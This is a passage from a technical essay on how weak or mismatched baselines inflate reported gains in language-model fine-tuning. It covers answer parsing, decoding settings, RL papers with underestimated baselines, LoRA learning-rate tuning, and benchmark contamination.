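| In the box or in a stated answer in the text (Lyu's own parser) | 9.8 |
| In the box first, then any answer letter in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The untrained model tended to write "The correct answer is B", and the trained model put the B in a box. The parser that produced the 1.0 figure also extracted answers from the untrained model that Lyu's parser had missed, so even the 9.8 figure is too high.

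Token limits cut off long replies before the final answer, and the parser marks those replies wrong. Suppose a limit of 300 tokens cuts off 4% of the baseline's GSM8K replies and 1% of the new method's, because the new method learned from short solutions. If 70% of the cut replies would have been right, the baseline loses 2.8 points and the new method 0.7, so the limit alone produces a 2.1-point gain. Verma recommends counting the replies that hit the limit before trusting any score.

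### Sampling seeds, decoding settings and machines

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the remaining conditions on nine released models with about 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They used MATH-500 and two much smaller sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40). Their seeds control how a model samples answers, not how it was trained, so the variation between seeds is decoding noise.

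| What they changed | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Sampling seed (20 runs) | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five compared) | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software (two programs) | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to p.

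Effects this large are partly due to the small size of the tests, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The software comparison is weak evidence because each model answered the 30 problems three times, so the scores of 22.2% and 17.7% amount to 20 and 16 right answers out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. The second model in that comparison scored 26.6% with both programs. The difference between clusters is harder to attribute to chance. If each cluster's score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is typical of these models, chance alone would produce a spread of about 4 points across five clusters. The observed spread was 8. On MATH-500 most models varied by less than 2 points between seeds, so scores on a test the size of GSM8K should be steadier than on AIME.

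Testing every model in the same set-up changed several conclusions. Open-RS3's developers, who made it by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, had reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, against 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model, and found that Open-RS3 scored slightly below the original on four of their six tests. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured Open-RS3 again in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and got 30.9%. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, still outperformed it, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and improving on the other tests too.

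Both models must be tested with the same questions, answer key and parser. The prompt, chat template, worked examples and decoding settings can differ, because users can choose them and one fixed choice may suit one model and handicap the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model. Evaluators who let these settings differ must search the same options for both models, on questions outside the test. They should also report the scores under identical settings, so that readers can see how much the choice of settings contributed.

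### One model, three MMLU scores

The software used to run a benchmark can change a model's score substantially. In 2023, LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored about 49% on MMLU in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, while Meta had reported about 63%. Hugging Face investigated by running the same model through three implementations of the benchmark.

| Implementation | How it decides the model's answer | LLaMA-65B |
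|---|---|---|
| The original code by Hendrycks and colleagues | Most probable of the four letters | 63.6% |
| HELM, from Stanford | Most probable token of all, which must be the right letter | 63.7% |
| EleutherAI's evaluation harness, as it was then | Most probable full answer, letter and option text together | 48.8% |

The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether they named the subject. The models' ranking changed along with their scores. Falcon-40B led LLaMA-65B by about 4 points in the harness but trailed it by about 8 in the original code. EleutherAI later changed the harness to match the original code.

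ARC-Challenge had a similar problem, which the Allen Institute for AI addressed in 2024 with OLMES, a proposed standard for evaluating models on multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze form, the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's text. Llama-3-8B scores about 60% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze form and about 79% in the multiple-choice form, both with 25 worked examples. Small or barely trained models often do better in the cloze form because they haven't learned to connect an option with its letter.

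OLMES uses fixed prompts with the same five worked examples, tests each model in both the cloze form and the multiple-choice form, where the model answers with a letter, and keeps the higher score. This suits comparisons of very different models but can mislead when measuring a fine-tuning gain. If the baseline does best in the cloze form and the fine-tuned model does best with letters, the gain may mean only that training taught the model to use letters. Reporting both scores for both models would reveal this.

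EleutherAI's evaluation harness stores a version number with each task and prints it beside the score. Its maintainers are supposed to raise the number whenever a change to the task could alter results. The harness also has separately named tasks for the letter and cloze forms of MMLU. A paper that used the harness but reports only "MMLU, 5-shot" omits the task name and version that the program printed.

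The version number covers the task definition but not the chat template, the GPU or the software that runs the model. Lyu also kept an exact copy of one fixed version of every parser, finalized the questions before generating any answers, and stored a hash of the question file with each set of answers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so anyone can confirm that both models saw the same questions.

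### Seven reinforcement-learning papers and their baselines

In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Some of the papers reported large gains from random rewards, or from rewarding a model for its own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the score in the model maker's report or in re-measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the seven papers, the reported baseline was much too low.

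The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. The baseline was 49.4%, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Prabhu worked on both that study and the essay, but at least two other groups had also measured about 64%.

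*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the model without that training.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent baselines. In the text, the Qwen maths models start at or near zero because they struggle to follow instructions, but in the results table the larger one scores 83.4% on MATH-500, close to the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

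Here are the MATH-500 scores from the three papers. For the first three rows, the score after training is the published baseline plus the reported gain.

| Model and reward | Published baseline | Re-measured baseline | After training | Published gain | Gain over re-measured baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
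| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, boxed format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, confidence | 83.4 | 82.9 | 88.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The model rewarded only for using the answer box fell below the re-measured baseline, though by less than the noise on 500 questions. An earlier version of the paper reported that gain as 16.4 points, which would put the model slightly above the baseline. Chandak and colleagues write that the trained model did worse than the correctly measured baseline in "quite a few cases" across the seven papers. The trained base models also scored below Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions, which reached 82.9% at 7 billion weights and 74.7% at 1.5 billion.

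The last column may understate the gains, because it subtracts a baseline measured by one team from a score measured by another. Chandak and colleagues didn't rerun the trained models, and a better set-up might have raised those models' scores too, in which case the published gains could be about right. Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a check for training on correct answers. They ran two other models that developers had trained this way from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the same conditions as the 64.3% baseline, these models scored 76.9% and 79.4%. Their gains of 12.6 and 15.1 points are close to the 14.2 in the table and about half of the 29.1 in the paper.

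The evidence supports the critics more strongly for random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that training with random rewards under the chat template only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already had without the template. Leaked test questions may also have contributed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes the explanation as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

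The Spurious Rewards team's post about filler prompts comes closest to a reply. The team agrees that baselines from different papers are hard to compare, and reports that its results hold across several prompts. Its filler prompt also scored higher than the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used, so the untrained model can score above 64.3%. But if a nonsense prompt adds 19.4 points without changing any weights, a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards is weak evidence that the training improved reasoning.

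### When fine-tuning teaches the answer format

Even when both models are tested under the same conditions, a gain may come mainly from the trained model learning to answer in the form the parser expects. Lyu measured this effect in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. He tested them on up to 500 questions each from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with parsers copied from public code, but 4.0 with his own parser, which reads both boxed and unboxed answers. Pooled over 46 comparisons, 82% of the gain came from the answer format (95% interval 77% to 87%). Lyu also had other language models read a sample of the replies, which gave an estimate of 77%.

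Even when the prompt requested a boxed letter, 79% of the gain still came from format, because the trained models followed the request more often. On a pair of 32-billion-weight models, the share was only about 2%, since the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both models boxed almost every answer that Lyu's parser could read, so the format gain was close to zero. These are not the gains in any published paper, since Lyu wrote the prompts and applied box-reading parsers to benchmarks whose developers don't score them that way. The experiment shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure its typical size.

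Fine-tuning can also change how often a model answers. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the Instruct model and 17.1% for the trained version. If missing answers count as wrong, the trained version could score higher without any gain in factual knowledge.

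A model that reliably ends with the answer in the right place is more useful if another program reads its answers. But a gain in format doesn't support a claim about reasoning, and testing different claims requires different baselines. In this extension of the invented GSM8K example, the new method still scores 72.0.

| Baseline | Score | New method's gain | Claim the gain supports |
|---|---|---|---|
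| Zero-shot | 70.0 | 2.0 | Training beats using the model as it comes |
| Few-shot, with eight worked examples | 71.2 | 0.8 | Training beats a longer prompt |
| Fine-tuned on format only | 71.6 | 0.4 | The content of the training helps, beyond the answer format |

Testing the trained model zero-shot against a few-shot baseline is a deliberate exception to the rule that both models get the same number of worked examples. It shows whether the training was worth doing when adding a few examples to the prompt takes almost no effort. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least pass this test. A complete comparison runs both models zero-shot and few-shot, because worked examples might also raise the trained model's score.

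The format-only baseline uses the same training procedure but removes the content that the team wants to credit for the gain. In reinforcement learning, the team rewards the model for using the required format, whether or not the answer is right. In ordinary fine-tuning, the team could train the model on its own earlier answers, rewritten into the required format, so that the format is the only new thing to learn.

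Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a format-only baseline. Their method rewards a model for being confident, without checking its answers. These are their GSM8K scores.

| Model | Untrained | Format reward only | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.1 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.7 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 74.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.2 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
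| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

On GSM8K, training with the confidence reward improved all six models, but the format reward improved three of them more. The confidence reward's advantage over the format reward was clearly larger than the noise only on Mistral, where it was 9.9 points. The confidence reward usually led on the other four benchmarks, but there the researchers trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training problems.

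A test prompt that copies the format of the training data can also favour the fine-tuned model. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1B and tested them with three prompt formats: the one used in training, a plain-language instruction, and the bare input and output. The bare format gave the lowest scores. The training format and the instruction gave similar scores for the finished models, but matching the training format made a large difference for versions of OLMo from early in pretraining. A gain that appears only with the training format is probably a gain in recognising that format, so a second prompt is worth testing, especially with small models.

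### A win that reversed in thinking mode

Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, have a thinking mode in which they write out long reasoning before answering. Verma trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME 2024 with thinking off and temperature zero. It scored 16.7 points higher than the original model, and he recorded this as a success. He then repeated the comparison with thinking on, averaging over several seeds.

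| | Untrained | Trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 10.0 | 26.7 | +16.7 |
| Thinking on | 45.8 | 22.2 | −23.6 |

Both comparisons used the same conditions for the two models, but that didn't protect him, because the conditions also have to suit the claim. People would normally use this model with thinking on, and in that mode the training cut its score by about half. The untrained model with thinking on also beat the trained model in either mode, so anyone who wanted the best maths answers would have been better off with the untrained one.

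Verma attributes the original win mostly to the way a single answer was extracted from each reply, not to better reasoning. The win was also weak statistical evidence, since the trained model solved 8 of 30 problems and the untrained model solved 3. Even if those 8 included all 3 that the untrained model solved, five wins and no losses give p = 0.06. He is more confident in the loss, which held up over several seeds.

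Verma reports that reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's GSM8K score from 81.7% to 94.85%. Both models were tested with the same script, parser and 2,048-token limit, but with thinking off. The gain could be much smaller with thinking on, because the original model may already solve many of the extra problems when it can reason at length. A paper about a model with a thinking mode should therefore report both models' scores in both modes, with a token limit high enough for the reasoning to finish.

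### Baselines copied from other papers

Running a baseline costs money, so researchers sometimes copy its score from the paper that introduced it. That score depends on the other team's prompt, parser and settings, which are usually not fully described. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the AIME 2024 settings behind 21 released models. Where the developers reported them, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of answers averaged per problem from 1 to 64.

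Tu and colleagues re-evaluated seven models under one common set-up and compared 14 published results with their own. Nine differed by more than 2 points, the size of the GSM8K gain in the invented table. Eight published scores were higher than the new ones, by up to 15.8 points, and six were lower, by up to 6.4. Most of these benchmarks are small, and some papers had averaged their scores differently, so the gaps mix noise with differences in method. Both can affect any comparison that uses a copied score.

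The errors may favour either model, but published errors are more likely to favour the new method. A team has more reason to look for a mismatch in the evaluation when its method loses to a copied baseline than when it wins.

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a study of language models applied to graph data, advises researchers to mark every copied number, and to copy only when the data splits, input features and tuning match. For the four benchmarks here, the equivalent would be matching the questions and task version, prompt, worked examples, template, parser, token limit, decoding settings and the effort spent tuning the baseline. The new paper and the one it copies from usually start from the same model, so the team can check most of these conditions by running that model in its own set-up before fine-tuning and comparing the result with the other paper's score for it. If the two scores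 agree to within the decoding noise, the conditions are probably close enough. If they differ by 3 points, a copied baseline can't support a claimed gain of 2 points.

Copying is also reasonable when the original model is no longer available, or when the gap is much larger than any plausible difference in conditions. For models of this kind, that can mean 20 points or more, as the filler prompt and the boxed answers show. In other cases, a copied score can go in the table as clearly marked background, with the claimed gain measured against a baseline the team ran itself. If the other team has published its model's answers, the new team can skip running the model and score those answers with its own parser, which removes at least one of the eight differences.

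## Giving the baseline the same tuning and preparation

A team can test LoRA with the right questions, prompt and parser and still report a score well below what LoRA can reach, because it trained LoRA with unsuitable settings. The main ones are the learning rate, LoRA's rank and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each update of the weights. Typically a team adjusts these until its new method works well, then trains the baseline once with the same values. The best settings differ between methods, so using the same values for both can give the new method an advantage of several points.

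### Why methods need different learning rates

At each training step the computer calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in the model's error (the loss), and moves the weights against it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate. If it is too low, training ends before the model has learned what it could, and if it is too high, each step overshoots.

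The highest stable learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss λw²/2, the minimum is at w = 0 and the gradient is λw, so one gradient descent step at learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. A rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, while any rate above 2/λ moves w further from it at every step. With λ = 1, a rate of 0.5 halves w each time. With λ = 10, the same rate multiplies w by −4 and training diverges. A real model has a different curvature in each direction, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit, so λ is then the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

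Some variants of LoRA start training at a point where the loss curves more sharply than it does for ordinary LoRA. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, so a change to an entry of A affects the output in proportion to the entries of B. Ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero. PiSSA, a popular variant, splits W into components ordered by size, puts the largest into A and B, and freezes the rest. This leaves the model's initial outputs unchanged, but the large entries in each matrix magnify the effect of changes to the other, so PiSSA needs smaller update steps.

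*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured starting curvature and the best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights. PiSSA's starting curvature was about 10 times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. For LoRA-GA, which sets its starting values from the gradient on the training data, the curvature was up to 100 times LoRA's and the best learning rate 18 times lower. Curvature therefore predicted the direction of the change in learning rate better than its size.

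The explanation is incomplete. Lee and colleagues measured curvature only at the start of training, where some variants are identical to LoRA. The simple theory also implies that PiSSA should be the first to fail at high learning rates. But on Llama-2-7B, PiSSA scored 27.8% on maths at a learning rate where the other methods fell to near zero on maths, code or both.

### One comparison at six learning rates

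Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 worked maths problems and tested it on GSM8K and MATH. The accuracies are averages over three runs, with rank 128 and batch size 64. A rate of 2e-5 means 0.00002.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.12 | 13.67 | 4.55 |
| 6.3e-5 | 13.23 | 18.11 | 4.88 |
| 2e-4 | 17.54 | 20.68 | 3.14 |
| 3.6e-4 | 19.73 | 20.59 | 0.86 |
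| 6.3e-4 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Each method's best | 20.46 | 20.68 | 0.22 |

A paper that trained both methods at a learning rate of 2e-5 would report a gain of 4.55 points over LoRA, or half of LoRA's own score. A paper that used 1.1e-3 would report that LoRA wins by 4.30 points. The two methods' best scores differ by only 0.22 points, well within the noise of three runs.

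The 2e-4 row is the most realistic case, because a team developing PiSSA would probably settle on the learning rate where PiSSA does best. If the team then trained LoRA at that rate, it would publish a gain of 3.14 points and could truthfully say that both methods used identical settings.

Trying several learning rates doesn't help if they all lie on one side of the baseline's best rate. Suppose the team had tried the same six rates, from 1.1e-5 to 2e-4, for each method. PiSSA's best score would have been 20.68 and LoRA's 17.54, so the false gain would still have been 3.14 points. LoRA's best score is at the top of that range, which is a warning sign that a higher rate might have done better.

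A poorly tuned baseline could also explain most of the hypothetical GSM8K gain. If LoRA scored 70.0 at the new method's learning rate but would have scored 71.6 at twice that rate, the new method's gain over tuned LoRA would be 0.4 points instead of 2.0.

### How often researchers tune LoRA

Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers (54 from major conferences and journals, 10 preprints) that propose a LoRA variant and compare it with ordinary LoRA. They counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned if the LoRA baseline was run with at least three values, and the rank as tuned if it was run with at least two. Settings tried only for the new method did not count.

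By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers did not tune LoRA's learning rate. Lee and colleagues say these papers used a fixed rate, although a few, such as the LoRA-GA paper, tried two. Only two papers tuned the batch size, and only one, which introduced a variant called FourierFT, tuned all three settings.

The count is lenient because a paper passed if it had tuned LoRA for just one combination of model and task. It is also weak evidence of how well papers tuned LoRA, since many of those that searched reported only the final best score, and a reader can't tell whether the range included LoRA's best rate. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues looked only at GPT-type models, so a paper that tuned LoRA on an older kind of model counted as untuned.

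A gain can be real even when tuning is missing, so Lee and colleagues ran the learning-rate searches themselves. They compared LoRA with nine variants, trying four learning rates for every tenfold increase, over ranges wide enough to contain each method's peak. They ran all ten methods on Qwen3-0.6B for maths and on Gemma-3-1B for commonsense questions. For most other combinations, they compared only LoRA and four variants. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the methods' best scores at rank 128.

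| Model | Task | Methods | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Maths | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Maths | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | Maths | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | Code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | Maths | 5 | 1.81 |

All ten methods peaked at about 37% on the commonsense questions. The gap reached 1.67 points on maths and 2.15 on code across ranks from 4 to 256 on Gemma-3-1B.

The learning rate mattered much more than the batch size. Tuning only the learning rate got PiSSA to about 20.6% on the Gemma maths test at each of the three batch sizes tried, while tuning only the batch size, with the learning rate fixed at 2e-5, got it to only 16.1%.

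These results are strong evidence against large gains but weaker evidence against gains of 1 or 2 points. Gaps of that size remain in the table, and some may be real. DoRA, which trains the direction and size of the weights separately, beat LoRA by 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on code at rank 8. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points on maths at low ranks and led by 0.33 at rank 256. A variant may therefore help at one rank and hurt at another, and testing only one rank can't show whether an improvement is general.

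Lee and colleagues also tested no model larger than 13 billion weights, and they ran each setting only once in the Llama experiments. They fixed some settings, including how the learning rate falls during training and which layers receive LoRA matrices. They took these mostly from PiSSA's code, and the DoRA and MiLoRA papers had used different ones. Each peak score is also slightly inflated because it is the best of several, though the inflation should be similar for methods searched over the same grid.

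### Variants that still win after a sweep

He et al., who picked their best epochs on GLUE by test score, also swept learning rates on GSM8K. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths problems at eight rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3, with rank 8 and one fixed seed. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 and LoRA 52.82, a gap of more than 11 points. Across all eight rates, the best score for any variant was 75.59, from LoRA+, which gives LoRA's A and B matrices different learning rates. That is one more problem solved than at LoRA's best score, 75.51.

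He and colleagues attribute the large early advantages over LoRA to LoRA's small first updates. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times larger, which helps when the learning rate is too low or training is too short. The advantage disappears once LoRA has a suitable learning rate. Two variants slightly outperformed LoRA on HumanEval's programming problems. The study used one seed, so a narrow win or loss is weak evidence about a particular variant, but the pattern across about 20 variants agrees with what Lee and colleagues found.

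Lee and colleagues name one exception, LoRA-One, which they didn't test. It builds its starting matrices from the gradient of a single full training step, and it reportedly beat LoRA by about 2% on a Llama model after a comprehensive sweep of learning rates. Of the papers they audited, only LoRA-One's and FourierFT's tuned both the learning rate and the batch size for LoRA.

A later paper, *One Rate Is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), defends another variant, AnLR-LoRA, against this kind of criticism. BA is a sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A, and standard training uses one learning rate for all of these column-row pairs. AnLR-LoRA gives each pair its own learning-rate multiplier, raising it for pairs that change slowly but in a consistent direction. The multipliers average 1, so the method redistributes the learning rate without raising it overall.

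A comparison of LoRA and AnLR-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B used eight commonsense and science tasks, including WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Across a sweep of learning rates, LoRA's average score varied by 16.5 points and peaked at 77.6. AnLR-LoRA beat LoRA at every rate and scored 81.0 in the main comparison, 3.4 points above LoRA's peak, so a badly chosen learning rate can't explain its lead.

Most of the gain comes from one task, however. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, LoRA scored 64.8 in the main comparison and AnLR-LoRA scored 82.4. Two other variants scored about 80, which suggests that something went wrong with LoRA on that task. OpenBookQA accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points between the two averages. On the other seven tasks the average gain is 1.5 points, with 3.9 on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on WinoGrande. The sweep also covers only one model. It makes the gain much more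 credible than a comparison at one rate would, but a reader would still want to know why LoRA scored so low on OpenBookQA.

### Why more seeds do not help

In the Gemma experiment at a learning rate of 2e-5, the standard deviation between runs was 0.39 points for LoRA and 0.17 for PiSSA. With three runs each, PiSSA's lead of 4.55 points has a standard error of 0.25. With fifty runs each, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the lead would still be close to 4.55. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the gap at that learning rate, but it doesn't bring LoRA closer to the score it would reach at a better one. The p-value would shrink, but it would still be wrong to conclude that PiSSA is the better method. Alderete and colleagues, for example, measured a lead for full fine-tuning over LoRA across 15 seeds, and it disappeared once they searched for better learning rates.

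Liu, Chang and Wu (2025), in *From Isolation to Alignment*, present repeated runs with different random seeds as the answer to doubts about a gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight tasks at once, including WinoGrande, ARC and GSM8K. Their method, Align-LoRA, adds a penalty that pushes the model to represent different tasks in similar ways. They ran Align-LoRA and three rival methods with three seeds each, and report that Align-LoRA beat one of the rivals, R-LoRA, by 2.09 points (p < 0.001).

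Their own table gives a smaller gap.

| Method | Average over three seeds | Standard deviation | Align-LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76.44 | 0.21 | 3.69 |
| R-LoRA | 79.01 | 0.24 | 1.12 |
| M-LoRA | 79.50 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Align-LoRA | 80.13 | 0.24 | |

The lead over R-LoRA is 1.12 points, about half the stated figure. That figure is close to the 2.07-point gap in the paper's main results, where R-LoRA scored 77.99, a point (about four standard deviations) below its three-seed average.

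The p-value is also doubtful. With three seeds, a paired t-test gives p below 0.001 only if the average difference is at least 18 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the two methods' scores vary independently between seeds, a lead of 1.12 gives p of about 0.03. Reaching 0.001 would require their scores to have a correlation of about 0.97 across seeds.

Correcting these figures would not fix the larger problem, which is that Liu and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 2e-4 and kept that rate in their seed experiment. They also tried a range of strengths for Align-LoRA's penalty, a setting the other methods don't have. Nothing in the paper shows that 2e-4 is a bad rate for R-LoRA or LoRA. The 1.12-point lead may be real, but changing the learning rate made a larger difference in every sweep above, and three seeds at one rate can't rule out the learning rate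 as the explanation.

### What an equal tuning budget means

With an equal tuning budget, the team uses the same number of training runs to tune each method and, for each method, picks the settings that score best on questions outside the test set. Each method has its own search range, wide enough that the best settings don't fall at its edge. The team then retrains each method at its chosen settings with new seeds and runs the test once.

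This definition is easy to apply when both methods have one important setting. It gets harder when the new method has more. On the Gemma maths test, 3 of the 12 learning rates that Lee and colleagues tried brought LoRA to at least 18.5%, about nine tenths of the best score. So suppose that a quarter of the range works for any setting, that the settings don't interact, and that the team picks combinations at random. If a share v of the combinations works, the chance that n runs include at least one of them is

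1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

| Settings to tune | Share of combinations that work | Chance of success in 11 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 96% | 11 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 51% | 47 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 16% | 191 |

An equal tuning budget can be biased against a complicated method. With 11 runs each, LoRA will almost certainly get a good learning rate, but a method with three settings will probably be badly tuned. Raising the budget to 191 runs each gives the complicated method enough runs to be tuned well and barely improves LoRA.

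The right tuning budget depends on the claim. A small budget answers a practical question, because someone who can do only 11 runs would get less from the complicated method. To claim that the method is better at its best, a team has to keep searching until neither method improves. A team can cover both by reporting each method's score after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs. If the new method scores higher only after 16, readers with less computing power are better off with LoRA.

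New methods usually come with default values for their extra settings. AnLR-LoRA, for example, has weights for its two signals, a cap on the multipliers and a warm-up period. If a team keeps such defaults, it may tune only the learning rate for both the new method and the baseline. But if it found the defaults through experiments on the same model and tasks, those runs count toward the new method's tuning budget. Runs spent on abandoned early versions of the method count too.

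LoRA also has a less visible advantage, since years of published work suggest good settings for it. But those settings transfer less easily than they seem to. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA at rank 4 was 5.6 times the best rate at rank 256. When they raised the batch size from 16 to 128, LoRA's best rate rose from 2e-4 to 1.1e-3. LoRA also multiplies BA by a scaling factor, and changing this factor has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. Lee and colleagues set it to 1 and He and colleagues set it to 2, so a good learning rate from one study may be a poor one for the other.

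Tuning and comparing both methods takes a moderate number of runs. Trying eight learning rates once for each of two methods takes 16 runs, and running five fresh seeds for each method at its best rate takes another 10. One run per rate is usually enough for the search, because scores often differ by several points between rates but by only a fraction of a point between seeds. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the batch size small or medium, starting with widely spaced rates, and abandoning the unpromising ones early.

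### Training every model on the task before testing

Models can also differ in how well their earlier training prepared them for a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines the effect of training on the test task, which means including material that resembles a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions or worked maths problems, in a model's general training. This isn't cheating, because the material doesn't include the test questions, but more of it raises a model's benchmark score.

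One study compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 clearly outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The study then gave every model the same amount of fine-tuning on similar tasks, using multiple-choice questions from other datasets for MMLU and worked problems for GSM8K. The older models gained more from this, and the newer models no longer had a significant advantage. This suggests that much of the original gap came from the newer models' greater familiarity with the type of question.

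Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Model rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, and they recommend making this step a standard part of evaluation.

The procedure shows which model will be best after fine-tuning for the task, so it is a useful check on methods that train on general or synthetic data and report a gain on a benchmark. If the new method in the invented example used such data and gained 2 points on GSM8K, the team could train both finished models on GSM8K's training problems and test them again. Scores of 74.3 and 74.4 would mean the method had mostly taught what ordinary training on such problems teaches. A remaining gap of 2 points would mean it had added something that such training doesn't replace.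 Because this training also teaches the answer format, it covers much of what a format-only baseline would check.

Giving the baseline the same tuning can't show which model is better for people who use them without fine-tuning. For those people, a model that can already handle multiple-choice questions or school maths has an advantage, even if a rival could be trained to do the same in a few hours. Equal tuning also doesn't remove the benefit of having memorised test questions.

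The extra round of fine-tuning also doesn't help much in a comparison like LoRA against PiSSA, where both methods have already trained on maths problems and the dispute is about how well each did so. The extra round needs its own learning rate, and using one rate for every model can bring back the bias that equal preparation was supposed to remove. Each model therefore needs its own small search here too.

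## Contaminated benchmarks and wrong answer keys

Even when two models get the same prompt, parser and tuning budget, their scores may not measure the skill in question. A model trained on the test questions may answer them from memory, and correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Test questions can get into a model's training data at two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, where people quote, discuss and republish benchmark questions. A team that fine-tunes the model usually can't inspect that data. The team can inspect its own fine-tuning data, but test questions turn up there too, word for word or reworded.

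Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate because the test questions are new to the model. But one benchmark's published questions can overlap with another's test set. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that a question about what a wave transfers (energy) appears in both MMLU and ARC-Easy, the easier part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

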